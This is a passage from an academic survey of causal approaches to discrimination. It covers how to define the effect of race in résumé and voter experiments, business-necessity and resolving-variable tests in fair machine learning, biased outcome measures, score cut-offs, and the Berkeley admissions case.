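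Mistaken perceptions are also hard to classify. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant, believing he is Black. Weinberger allows that this might not be racial discrimination, because the applicant isn't Black, but admits that many would disagree. The legal scholars Angela Onwuachi-Willig and Mario Barnes disagree because they think the wrong lies in the employer's response to the social meaning of race, whatever the applicant's race.

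The modularity argument also applies to perceptions of race. If neighbourhoods and criminal records are part of race, then beliefs about them are presumably part of perceiving race.

*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) develops this with the example of a prosecutor who reads two arrest files. One arrestee is Black and the other white, and neither has a prior arrest. A prosecutor who knows that Black people run a higher risk of arrest may find the clean record surprising for the Black arrestee and ordinary for the white one. If both arrests took place in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor will expect to find the Black arrestee there and not the white one. Most researchers would say that the files differ only in race, but matching them on prior arrests or neighborhood makes the arrestees differ in how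 unusual that record or neighborhood seems for someone of their race.

They compare this to an experiment in a society that believes in witches. Two audiences watch a woman mutter and wave a small stick. The audience shown a woman with warts and a pointed hat sees a witch casting a spell with a wand. The other sees a lady moving a branch and talking to herself. It would be odd to say that both audiences saw the same act and differed only about who did it.

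Psychologists have found something similar with race. In studies that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black, and more likely to classify someone as Black if he wore low-status clothes. Other studies found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about a person's class and criminal record.

Researchers who statistically adjust for class and criminal record must therefore either deny that such beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black, which looks doubtful given these studies, or accept that the adjustment removes part of the effect they set out to measure. If they accept this and adjust anyway, they presumably hold the moral view, which may be right, that two people have a claim to equal treatment only when their class and records match.

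Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study of prosecutors by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that Black and white arrestees with similar charges and records were prosecuted at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect on charging. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that similar rates rule out discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat equal records equally. But someone might think it fair for a prosecutor to give less weight to a Black arrestee's record because discriminatory policing helped to produce it. That person wouldn't regard a lower charging rate for Black arrestees as discrimination against white ones, and could regard equal rates as a failure to allow for that policing.

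This shows that the finding needs a moral premise, but not quite that race and the rest of the file are inseparable. A causal model can treat the prosecutor's interpretation as a mediator, so that race affects how the prosecutor reads the record and that reading affects the charge. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject such descriptions because they think saying that race "interacts with" a clean record is like saying that the letter "e" interacts with the letters "ffect" when someone reads "effect". Leavitt points out that researchers can't determine whether a name prompts both perceptions at once or one by way of the other, because the sequence occurs inside the observer's head.

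The objection that employers judge the same credential differently depending on race matters less for résumé experiments than it seems to. If employers think less of a degree when the applicant is named Jamal, the lower callback rate includes that effect, which hardly excuses the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan's finding that a better résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more is consistent with this account. The objection is more serious when a researcher subtracts the effect of this reinterpretation and calls the remainder the effect of race itself.

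### Bundles and signals

The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that race as a whole can't vary on its own, but they describe it as a "bundle of sticks" made up of separable parts. A researcher can't change the whole bundle in an experiment, but can change one part, such as a name, and measure the effect.

Weinberger complains that "Race as a Bundle of Sticks" doesn't explain what makes something a stick, or how the sticks relate to the bundle. The way Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names for their résumés shows why this matters. They took names from the birth certificates of Black and white children, then surveyed people about them. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African-American names, because respondents didn't recognise them as African-American. If the name mattered as a *part* of race, Maurice should have served as well as Jamal. But the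 experimenters needed names from which employers would infer the applicant's race.

Kohler-Hausmann worries instead that changing one component of race may change the others. If researchers sent out a large number of applications from fictitious Jamals in one city, employers there might change their idea of who is called Jamal. Mossé and colleagues think that researchers can ignore this effect in small experiments, but not in a sweeping change of policy.

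Weinberger's own proposal treats the name as a *signal*, something that reliably goes with race and that employers use to detect it. This makes the experiment slightly unusual. Normally, when a researcher sets a variable by intervention, its value no longer carries any information about its causes. But a name that carried no information about race would be useless here. So the experimenter gives the applicant the name she would plausibly have had if she were white, and leaves everything else as it is for a Black applicant. With S for the signal, this is the nested counterfactual

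```
Y(Black, S(white))
```

and it has the same form as the indirect effects in the previous section. In a graph that includes the name, then, the résumé experiment measures an *indirect* effect of race. It becomes a direct effect if the analyst leaves the name out.

Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. A dealer who wants to know whether authenticity raises prices can't turn a forgery into an original, but can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Using a label to test the effect of authenticity doesn't imply that authenticity is just a label. The proposal also covers studies in which no one alters a signal directly. Some researchers have compared the racial mix of drivers police stop by day and by night, assuming that darkness hides a driver's race. A larger disparity by day is evidence that the police use race when they can see it.

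This approach works best when there are few signals. Kohler-Hausmann imagines a test of sex discrimination in which a man and a woman attend interviews in the same dress. This is obviously a bad comparison, since a dress means something different on a man. Weinberger discusses a real case, a play that some academics staged after the first presidential debate of 2016. A man performed Hillary Clinton's part and a woman performed Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction doesn't show that the debate's viewers were free of bias against Clinton, because people react differently to a smiling man. A fair comparison might require the actor to smile less, and then perhaps to change his posture and jokes as well. Weinberger concedes that as this list of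 changes grows, the question of how viewers would have treated Clinton as a man loses any clear causal meaning.

Mossé and colleagues argue that the proposal doesn't answer the modularity argument. To keep race separate from everything else in the graph, Weinberger has to count universities, class and social position as signals of race rather than parts of it, which amounts to adopting the thin view. The criticism is fair if the aim is to persuade someone who holds the thick view. For a single résumé experiment, though, Weinberger needs only the weaker assumption that employers learn the applicant's race, and little else, from the name. Even this assumption is doubtful, given the evidence that names also convey class.

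Weinberger has a practical reason for not giving up on causal claims about race. In a typical hiring decision, nothing stops an employer from rejecting someone out of simple dislike, so a law against racial discrimination has to distinguish that from rejecting her because of her race. It couldn't do this if changing her race meant changing everything about her. The argument shows what the law would lose if race were inseparable from everything else, but it doesn't show that race is separable.

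### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues try to keep both the thick view and the causal claim. They think the mistake in the modularity argument is the assumption that race and the things that make it up must all appear in one model.

One model of the pecking bird describes objects by shade, as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise. The other describes them only as red or blue. A translation rule, called an *alignment*, connects the models by counting crimson and scarlet as red, and cyan and turquoise as blue. The simpler model is *causally consistent* with the detailed one if changing the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. The two models are consistent here because this bird pecks at anything red. If it pecked only at crimson, there would be no single answer to what happens when a blue object turns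 red.

On this account, race belongs in the simpler model. The detailed model contains a person's ancestry, appearance, name, schooling, work and so on, and a theory of race provides the rule that translates these details into a race. Changing someone's race means changing enough of the details for the rule to give a different result. Modularity has to hold only within each model, and race never appears in the same model as the name. The argument that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination therefore fails, even on the thick view.

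But the models may not be consistent. An experimenter can change the race that a résumé suggests by replacing Greg with Jamal, or by replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. These changes may well have different effects on callbacks. If they do, there is no single effect of race on callbacks until someone decides how to combine the two effects. Mossé and colleagues say it is an open question whether any plausible rule is even approximately consistent across different settings.

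They also admit that a consistent model wouldn't show which comparison matters morally. A résumé typical of people called Greg may describe very few people called Jamal. They think the comparison can still make sense, for example if an auditor believes that Black students from mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates. But finding no gap between those two groups would reveal little about Black applicants from other schools.

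Their account does clear up a common confusion by showing that an experimenter can keep a trait fixed without treating it as separate from the attribute. Suppose an experimenter sends a man and a woman to interviews, both in skirts, to find out how employers treat men who don't conform to expectations about dress. The experimenter keeps the clothing the same because dress is part of gender, and may simply have a moral reason to be interested in that comparison.

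### Letting other traits vary with race

Sen and Wasow think that causal methods can handle race if researchers study one component of it at a time, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that this leaves out what race is. Leavitt argues that both sides wrongly assume that a causal effect of race has to hold everything else equal, and uses the example of the prosecutor. Whether someone counts as Black or white depends on actual or presumed descent, which stays the same when the place of arrest changes. A white man arrested in Brownsville may be atypical, but he is still white. So a researcher can combine either race with any neighbourhood and any record, and ask how a prosecutor would respond to each file.

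The *all-else-equal effect* compares a Black and a white arrestee with the same neighbourhood and record. The *within-race effect* compares each at the neighbourhoods and records usual for their own group, for example a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white arrestee on the wealthy Upper East Side. If v stands for a combination of neighbourhood and record, and Y for the average charging rate, the formulas are

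```
all-else-equal effect = sum over v of [Y(Black, v) − Y(white, v)] × weight(v)

within-race effect    = sum over v of Y(Black, v) × weight(v | Black)
                      − sum over v of Y(white, v) × weight(v | white)
```

The all-else-equal effect uses one set of weights for both races, while the within-race effect uses a separate set for each. The researcher chooses the weights, perhaps based on statistics about real arrests.

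Leavitt applies this to an experiment on voters by Marques Zárate and colleagues. A national sample of Hispanic adults read about a state representative seeking re-election, either Josh Martin, described as White, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard a campaign speech that was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken in either an American or a native accent. One actor made all the recordings, which were the same for both candidates. Respondents rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined voting intention, trust, liking and feeling represented.

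For the weights, Leavitt used the candidates for the US House of Representatives who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Of the 49 Anglo candidates, 96 per cent spoke with an American accent. Of the 77 Hispanic candidates, 83 per cent spoke with a native one. The average ratings for the two Spanish versions of the speech were:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
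| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The two candidates do about equally well in each column, so the all-else-equal effect is −0.01 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03), with no detectable preference for the Hispanic candidate. The within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15). It mostly compares a Hispanic candidate who has a native accent (0.62) to an Anglo candidate who has an American accent (0.49).

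Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward a Hispanic candidate if he campaigns the way Hispanic candidates usually do. A sceptic would say that they reward a native accent, since the Anglo candidate gains just as much from one. Both descriptions fit all four numbers in the table. Choosing between them depends on whether speaking native Spanish is part of being a Hispanic candidate, which a larger sample wouldn't settle.

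These two estimates cover only the Spanish versions of the speech. When the speech was in English, voters preferred the Hispanic candidate even though the recording was identical. Leavitt estimates this preference at 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20, among respondents whose perception of the candidate's ethnicity depended on the name and label. So the preference does not always disappear when language stays the same.

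The experiment also gives some support to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann. Although the text had stated each man's ethnicity outright, 35 per cent of respondents took the Anglo candidate to be Hispanic when he spoke Spanish with a native accent, compared with 8 per cent when he spoke English. When the Hispanic candidate spoke Spanish with an American accent, 35 per cent took him to be white, compared with 6 per cent when he spoke English. In separate ratings, people thought the name Josué sounded more foreign, somewhat more working-class and less Republican than white-sounding names, so changing the name probably changed more than perceived ethnicity.

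Randomisation makes the people who read one file comparable to the people who read another, and Leavitt proves that this is enough to estimate both effects. Most experimenters also make race independent of the other traits *in the files*, so that a long record is equally common in Black and white ones. They think this removes confounding, the distortion that arises when groups differ in other ways. In Leavitt's analysis, it doesn't make the estimate any more valid. If researchers then take their weights from the design, as nearly all do, it only determines which effect they estimate, the all-else-equal one. Leavitt cites a review of experiments that vary several traits at once, in which 88 per cent of the articles made every value of every trait equally likely and fewer than 4 per cent gave a theoretical reason for their choice.

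This is a convincing reply to the claim that causal methods can't handle the thick view of race. It also limits what Hu can claim about the role of morality, since a moral reason for choosing an effect doesn't make the estimate of that effect a moral judgement. But a within-race effect is not enough to establish discrimination. Suppose a prosecutor ignores race and charges 80 per cent of arrestees with long records and 20 per cent of the others. If 60 per cent of Black arrestees and 30 per cent of white arrestees have long records, the prosecutor charges 56 per cent of the Black arrestees and 38 per cent of the white ones. The within-race effect is 18 percentage points and the all-else-equal effect is zero. Whether the 18-point gap is grounds for complaint against the prosecutor, the police or nobody depends on what one thinks of using the records.

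Leavitt allows for mixed effects, which keep some traits the same and let others vary with race. In a study of police violence, a researcher might compare civilians of different races who are alike in whether they openly carry a weapon, but whose clothes and neighbourhoods differ as they usually do. Health researchers have worked like this for years. The US Institute of Medicine excludes differences due to clinical need or patients' preferences from its definition of a racial disparity in care. Some researchers therefore hold health equal across racial groups but let income differ, because they think sicker patients should get more care and richer ones shouldn't. Their definition of the effect includes a judgment about which influences are legitimate.

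### What to state before reporting a direct effect of race

A researcher could accurately report that employers in the 2004 experiment received résumés with similar education and experience, and that changing the name from one people associate with white applicants to one they associate with Black applicants reduced callbacks by a third. That is already strong evidence against those employers. To call it "the direct effect of race", the researcher would have to add several claims.

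The researcher should say whose situation changes and how. In this case the employers saw a different name, and no applicant changed race. If the names also suggest class or a criminal record, the researcher should say so and state whether the effect includes employers' reactions to those signals.

A study's report should list the traits that stay the same when race changes and those that change with it. Where traits vary, it should also give the weights and their source. Leavitt suggests that a study might publish several effects side by side, which seems right whenever the choice among them reverses the conclusion, as it did with the Spanish speeches.

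The report should also show the graph, including any mediators that the researcher considered and left out. If a mediator is disputed, as labour-market segmentation is in Hu's example, readers need the direct effect both with and without it.

Finally, the researcher should give a reason for each trait they hold constant. The reason may be a claim about the attribute, such as that a college degree is not part of anyone's race, which a sociologist might help assess. It may instead be a claim about fair treatment, such as that employers are entitled to prefer applicants with degrees. This second claim requires an argument that the degree is relevant to the job.

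## Judging whether a mediator is relevant to the decision

Under the most common test of legitimacy, a path is acceptable if its mediator is relevant to the purpose of the decision. The construction company can therefore defend its strength test by describing the work, but the accounting firm can't. The test is difficult to apply because someone has to decide what makes a mediator relevant and how much weight a relevant mediator should get.

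### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable *resolving* if people accept the attribute's effect on it as non-discriminatory. Under their sceptic's rule, a decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if any path leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable.

An analyst at the construction company would mark the strength test as resolving, because builders need to be strong. There is then unresolved discrimination only if sex also affects hiring in some other way, such as through a manager who prefers men. At the accounting firm the test is not resolving, so the path through it counts as unresolved discrimination even if every manager is fair.

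Under the benevolent observer's rule, only paths through a proxy are suspect. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives the example of playing Candy Crush, a mobile phone game, which helps a model only because it is a rough guide to a person's sex. Kilbertus and colleagues count a decision as free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy would make no difference to it:

```
P(decision | do(proxy = p)) = P(decision | do(proxy = p'))   for all p, p'
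```

The "do" means setting the proxy to a value, rather than selecting people who already have that value. So a firm discriminates by proxy if making every applicant take up Candy Crush would change its hiring rate.

Someone still has to choose the labels, which a later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls". Relevance to the decision is the usual reason for calling a variable resolving. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use the term *business necessity* for this kind of relevance and count any disparity that it doesn't cover as discriminatory. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* treats "business necessities" and "resolving variables" as two names for one idea. (US law has a defence of the same name, with requirements of its own.)

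### When anything predictive counts as relevant

The accounting firm might find from its records that accountants who pass the strength test take two fewer sick days a year. Employers reasonably care about attendance. If predicting attendance is enough to make strength relevant to the job, then the firm does not discriminate by using the test.

Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, worry about this standard. They cite surveys by Albach and Wright, who asked 2,157 online workers what makes it fair for an algorithm to use a piece of information. "Relevance" explained most of the answers. When the surveys also offered "increases accuracy" as a reason, it became clear that people had mostly meant accuracy by "relevance". Regoli and colleagues point out that if a decision-maker may use everything that correlates with the outcome, "we hardly have indirect discrimination at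 all". Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, make the same point about machine learning, where developers want the features that improve predictions and so could claim a business necessity for nearly all of them.

A stricter standard would require the mediator to help someone do the job, not merely to be more common among people who do it well. This excludes Candy Crush. It may not exclude the accountants' strength test, because being fit probably prevents some illness. The test seems wrong because strength contributes so little to accounting, while requiring it excludes so many women.

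That suggests treating relevance as a matter of degree, and *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) offers a way to measure it. The paper defines *path-specific excess loss* as how much worse a model's predictions become when it must remove the effect along one path, and divides the reduction in the gap between groups by this loss. The ratio would be much lower for the builders than for the accountants, where it would be high because dropping the strength test would close a ten-point gap and make attendance only slightly harder to predict.

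This matches most people's intuitions about the two firms. But in the simplest example that Plečko and Bareinboim give, a model can remove the indirect path only by ignoring the mediator. A construction company that did this could no longer tell strong women from weak women, or strong men from weak men, so part of the loss would have nothing to do with the difference between the sexes. The ratio also has no natural cut-off, so someone still has to decide how large a gap a given amount of accuracy justifies.

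Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, instead separate permission to use a variable from permission to create a disparity with it. They call a few variables *critical*, such as weightlifting ability for a firefighter or a coding test for a software engineer. A disparity that these variables fully explain is exempt from complaint. An employer may also use other variables that help to predict performance, such as reference letters, but only to the extent that they don't add to the disparity. The accounting firm could therefore use fitness to predict attendance if it could do so without reducing women's chances. This seems better than banning every merely predictive variable or excusing them all, but Dutta and colleagues assume that the analyst already knows which variables are critical.

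### When the outcome measure is biased

All these versions of the test compare a mediator with some record of success. If the record is biased, predicting it is weak evidence that the mediator is relevant to the decision. At a construction company where supervisors underrate women, for example, strength will predict good ratings partly because men are stronger on average and supervisors prefer men.

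Dutta and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a hiring model on its own past decisions, which gave weight to an aptitude test that favours one sex and isn't critical to the job. A model that reproduces those decisions perfectly continues the old discrimination in full. It still satisfies *equalized odds*, a popular criterion that compares error rates between groups, because its error rate is zero for both sexes.

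Hospitals and insurers face a similar choice between predicting patients' costs and predicting their illnesses when they look for patients who need extra care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compares the Black and white patients whom an algorithm would class as high-risk. With total cost as the outcome, the two groups differed by 0.47 on the study's measure (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52). With active chronic conditions as the outcome, the difference was not statistically significant (−0.04 to 0.16). Someone who judged a mediator's relevance by cost would therefore have used an outcome that leads to different treatment of the two groups.

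A biased outcome measure can even make a mediator look useful when including it makes predictions of the real outcome worse. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) discuss risk scores that predict arrest because nobody has a full record of crime. They show that a developer should leave out a feature if, given the other features in the model, it is correlated positively with arrest but negatively with crime, or the reverse. Neighbourhood may well be such a feature.

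The numbers below are invented, but they show how this can happen. Half the people in each of two neighbourhoods offend often and the other half occasionally. Each year, police in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood arrest 80 per cent of the frequent offenders and 40 per cent of the others. In the lightly patrolled one, they arrest 40 and 10 per cent. Now take only the people whom police arrested last year:

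| Neighbourhood | Share who offend often | Chance of arrest next year |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily patrolled | 67% | 67% |
| Lightly patrolled | 80% | 34% |

An arrest is weaker evidence of frequent offending where police arrest more people, so the arrested residents of the heavily patrolled neighbourhood are less likely to be frequent offenders, but they are about twice as likely to be arrested again. A score that uses neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better but crime worse. If more Black people live where patrols are heavy, the path from race through neighbourhood to the score will look highly relevant to anyone who checks it against arrests.

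Sometimes the record is incomplete as well as biased. Regoli and colleagues point out that a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Similarly, if a construction company has only ever hired people who passed its strength test, its managers may be right that the others would have built badly, but they can't confirm it from the company's records.

### Giving a relevant mediator too much weight

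Even with a perfect record of job performance, deciding that strength is relevant to building work doesn't determine how much weight it should get. Grabowicz and colleagues object that methods that treat some causal paths as fair usually don't limit how much influence passes along them. An employer who wants to hire fewer women could then keep the strength test and give it more weight.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose a limit. If a path is legitimate, the attribute should affect the prediction along that path by the same amount as it affects the true outcome:

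```
effect of A on the prediction, along the path  =  effect of A on the outcome, along the path
```

If a path is not legitimate, the effect on the prediction should be zero.

Suppose the construction company rates each applicant's lifting from 0 to 100, and women average 20 points lower than men. Each point raises a builder's chance of doing the job well by 0.4 percentage points. The company's hiring score is supposed to estimate that chance, but it adds 0.6 percentage points for each lifting point.

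```
sex → strength → performance:   20 × 0.4  =   8 points lower for women
sex → strength → score:         20 × 0.6  =  12 points lower for women
excess                                    =   4 points
```

The company can justify 8 of the 12 points by the demands of the work. It can't justify the other 4 that way, even though they arise through a mediator that everyone accepts as relevant.

Those 4 points can lead the company to reject a better applicant. For example, a woman might score 20 points lower than a man on lifting but have experience that raises her chance of doing the job well by 10 percentage points. She is 2 percentage points more likely than he is to do it well (10 − 8), but the company's score puts her 2 points behind him (10 − 12). The extra weight on strength does harm by letting strength outrank other qualities, so it wouldn't change the order of applicants who differed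 only in strength.

A model can give a factor too much weight without anyone intending it. Grabowicz and colleagues describe loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and also charge non-white applicants more. A developer trains a model on those rates and leaves out race, as the law may require. In their example, zip code is correlated with race, so the model uses it, although the clerks never did. The stronger the correlation, the more weight zip code gets. Salary is not correlated with race in the example, but if it were, it would pick up some of race's weight too. A hiring model could overvalue strength in the same way if it were trained, without data on sex, on the ratings of managers who marked women down.

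Leaving sex out of the data is therefore a poor way to give strength its proper weight. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend removing the protected attribute's own influence while preserving the influence that the other features had when the attribute was in the model. Kilbertus and colleagues conclude that a simple linear model without access to the attribute generally can't remove the attribute's unresolved influence without also removing the influence that passes through resolving variables.

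Plečko and Bareinboim test their rule on COMPAS, the reoffending score made by the company Northpointe. In data from Broward County, Florida, race affected actual reoffending by 5.06 percentage points through criminal history and the seriousness of the charge. It affected Northpointe's predictions by 7.73 points through the same factors. In their hypothetical court case, this path was not legitimate, so the whole 7.73 points counted against the company. If the court had accepted the path, only the excess of 2.67 points would have counted. The margins of error on the two estimates are 1.24 and 1.53 points, so the true excess could be much smaller.

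The rule improves on excusing a path altogether, but it depends entirely on the outcome being measured accurately. If supervisors underrate women so much that strength appears to lower their performance by 12 points instead of 8, a score that lowers women's chances by 12 points will pass. When reoffending is measured by arrests, heavier policing could inflate the effect that a risk score has to match.

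### What a cut-off adds

Scores are usually percentages, but a hiring decision is yes or no, and turning a score into a decision can greatly widen a gap between groups. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that used to hire 51 per cent of men and 49 per cent of women, and that knows nothing about applicants except their sex. The most accurate score is 0.51 for every man and 0.49 for every woman. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The scores preserve the old gap of 2 percentage points, but the cut-off widens it to 100.

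They call the difference between the decision and the score the *margin complement*. With S for the score, Y for the true outcome and t for the cut-off, it is

```
M = 1 − S   if S ≥ t   (hired)
M = 0 − S   if S < t   (rejected)
```

The decision is S plus M, so an analyst can estimate the effect of the attribute on each part separately, along any path. Plečko and Bareinboim use this to define two strengths of business necessity. Writing CE(·) for the effect of the attribute along one path:

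```
path not legitimate:          CE(S) = 0        and  CE(M) = 0
weak business necessity:      CE(S) = CE(Y)    and  CE(M) = 0
strong business necessity:    CE(S) = CE(Y)    and  CE(M) can take any value
```

Under weak necessity, a company's cut-off may reproduce the difference in real performance but must not add to it, whereas under strong necessity it may add any amount.

Suppose the construction company's applicants differ only in strength. Men's lifting scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100, and women's from 0 to 80. The original hiring score is 20 plus 0.6 for each lifting point, and the corrected one is 30 plus 0.4 for each lifting point. The company hires everyone whose hiring score is at least 50.

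| Hiring score | Effect through strength on the score | Added by the cut-off | Effect on hiring | Weak necessity | Strong necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 13 | 25 | fails | fails |
| Corrected | 8 | 17 | 25 | fails | passes |

Both scores reach 50 at a lifting score of 50, which 62.5 per cent of men and 37.5 per cent of women achieve. The company therefore hires the same people before and after the correction, yet it fails the strong criterion with one score and passes with the other. This is awkward for strong necessity, because no woman who lost a job under the original score would get one under the corrected score. In a more realistic case, where applicants also differ in experience, the correction would help some women. An auditor should still check who gets hired as well as whether the score is accurate.

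Weak necessity has the opposite problem of being very hard to satisfy. If the company hired by lottery, giving each applicant a chance equal to their score, the gap in hiring would be 8 points, but the company would regularly reject strong applicants in favour of weak ones. It could instead set a lower cut-off for women, but then sex would directly affect the decision.

It seems reasonable to ask whether the job itself needs a cut-off. If two people carry a beam together and each must be able to lift 40 kilograms, the work requires a minimum standard. A cut-off that only separates applicants with a 51 per cent chance of doing well from those with a 49 per cent chance is much harder to defend. It may be convenient because a company has few vacancies, but the building work doesn't require it.

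Plečko and Bareinboim also apply these criteria to COMPAS, this time assuming that a court has accepted the path through criminal history. They find that, through this path, race affects Northpointe's score less than it affects reoffending. Their earlier paper found the reverse for the predictions, so the result may depend on which version of the prediction an auditor examines. Using a 50 per cent risk threshold to decide whom to detain widens the difference between the groups, and the court in their example has not said whether that is allowed.

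They say the smaller effect on the score is no cause for concern, although their formulas require the two effects to be *equal*. Their informal reading is better than the formulas if the aim is to protect the disadvantaged group. A construction company that gave strength slightly less weight than the work justifies might hire a few weaker builders, but women would have no reason to complain.

### Paths that are only partly legitimate

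Strength and playing Candy Crush both give information about a person's sex, but strength also affects how well someone can do building work. We can test whether a trait is more than a sign of sex by checking whether it still predicts performance among people of the same sex. If women who play the game build as well as women who don't, and the same is true of men, playing it is useful only as a sign of sex. But stronger women should be better builders than weaker women.

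The same comparison can show how much of a mixed path's effect is legitimate. At the construction company, an analyst who compared women with women and men with men would find that each lifting point is associated with an extra 0.4 percentage points of performance, but the company's score adds 0.6. If the extra 0.2 arose because strength was serving as a proxy for sex, the score uses strength partly as a qualification and partly as a proxy, and two thirds of the path's effect is legitimate. The comparison can mislead when something else affects both strength and performance. For example, builders with years of site work may be both stronger and more skilled, in which case 0.4 would overstate what strength itself contributes.

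An analyst can sometimes judge relevance better by drawing the graph in more detail. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* distinguishes two paths from group to exam answer. If two groups differ in the ability that a question is supposed to measure, the path through that ability is permissible, provided the exam is meant to test it, while a path that bypasses the ability is unfair. According to the professional standards for testing, which the commentary quotes, it is often unclear which path explains a gap, and both may contribute. The company's strength test could have the same problem. If its weights have handles made for large hands, women will get lower results partly because they are weaker and partly because they can't grip the equipment. A graph that shows only the test result combines these two routes, so a company that defends the result as relevant will also be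 defending the effect of the handles.

Finer distinctions can make the effects harder to estimate, particularly when one variable lies on both an accepted path and a rejected one. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), which allows business-necessity exceptions for text that AI systems write, handles such cases by assuming that people would keep their rank within their group. In the hiring example, this would mean that a woman who is stronger than 70 per cent of otherwise similar women would, as a man, have been stronger than 70 per cent of similar men. That is plausible for strength, but nobody can observe how strong she would have been as a man.

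*PopResume* takes a simpler approach, sorting the mediators in a résumé into job-relevant qualifications and demographic proxies, with a separate effect for each set. Qualifications and proxies can influence each other, so the effect through one set depends on whether the analyst changes it before or after the other. *PopResume* averages the effects from the two orders. This is practical for auditing many résumés, but each mediator has to go entirely into one set, and some, such as strength at the construction company, belong partly in both.

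Dutta and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which the decision-maker misuses a mediator that really is critical. A coding test measures ability but gives every man an extra point. An aptitude test measures the same ability without the extra point. A model subtracts the aptitude result from the coding result, which cancels out ability and leaves only the extra point, so the model selects people purely by sex. Yet the only path from sex to the decision runs through the coding test, which everyone agrees is critical for a software engineer. The model would therefore pass under a method that sorts paths by their mediators.

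They conclude that part of a disparity can be inexcusable even when it passes through a critical variable, and they list six properties that a measure of that part should have. For example, it should never increase when an analyst adds a variable to the critical set, and it should be zero when every variable is critical. They construct a measure with all six properties but acknowledge that other measures could have them too. Two analysts could therefore agree on the causal graph and on which variables are critical, and still report different amounts of unexcused disparity.

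## Judging mediators shaped by choice or earlier injustice

Even when a mediator is relevant to the job, the path through it can be unfair, depending on how the difference between men and women arose. A construction company has a good reason to prefer applicants who have worked steadily, because people learn building by doing it. But many people would still object to the path from sex through work history to hiring, because women often have gaps in their careers that arose because they had no child care or because earlier employers turned them away.

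### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of the 8,442 men and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate school. Chance could hardly explain so large a gap. But individual departments made the admissions decisions, and when Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined each department separately in a 1975 paper in *Science*, they found little sign of bias against women.

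The six largest departments together admitted 44 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men, including Department A, which admitted 82 per cent of its women and 62 per cent of its men. The other two admitted men at a higher rate, but by only 3 and 4 percentage points. Women did worse overall because of where they applied. About half of the men applied to the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7 per cent of the women.

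The choice of department is therefore a mediator between sex and admission. If each of the six departments had admitted women at the same rate as men, women's overall rate would still have been about 30 per cent. So the direct effect for women was close to zero, and the whole 14-point gap came through the choice of department. If each department had admitted men at its rate for women, men's overall rate would have risen from 44 to about 51 per cent, mainly because of Department A.

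These calculations assume that no unmeasured factor affects both where people apply and whether they get in. Bickel and the statistician William Kruskal discussed one possible factor of this kind, an applicant's home state. The admissions figures also don't measure how qualified the applicants were. If the women who applied to a mostly male department were unusually well qualified, equal admission rates would be a sign of discrimination against them.

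Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees seemed "quite fair on the whole", but they did not call the outcome fair. They blamed earlier stages of education, which steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

The verdict on the committees could also change if a department had advertised its courses in a way that put women off, or had a reputation for treating them badly. Women's choice of department would then partly reflect the department's own conduct, so the department could hardly cite that choice in its defence.

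The arrow from department to admission could also reflect discrimination. Suppose the university gave less money to subjects that attracted women, so those departments had fewer places. The university would then be discriminating even if every committee were fair and every applicant chose freely. A graph of individual applicants would not show this, because it treats each department's number of places as fixed. The 1973 admissions figures are compatible with all of these explanations.

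### When a choice excuses the difference

An obvious defence of Berkeley is that the women chose their departments. Philosophers known as luck egalitarians, such as Ronald Dworkin and Gerald Cohen, defend a general version of this idea. Roughly, they think an inequality is unfair if it comes from bad luck and acceptable if people are responsible for it through their choices. The corresponding test for causal graphs counts a path as legitimate if it runs through a free choice.

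It is hard to say which choices are free. An arrow from sex to choice of department means that some women would have chosen differently had they been men. The test can't treat every influence of sex on a preference as making the choice unfree, because then no path through a choice would pass. Nor can it ignore all such influences, because then even a path through a hostile advertising campaign would pass. So the test needs an account of which influences are acceptable, and the graph doesn't provide one.

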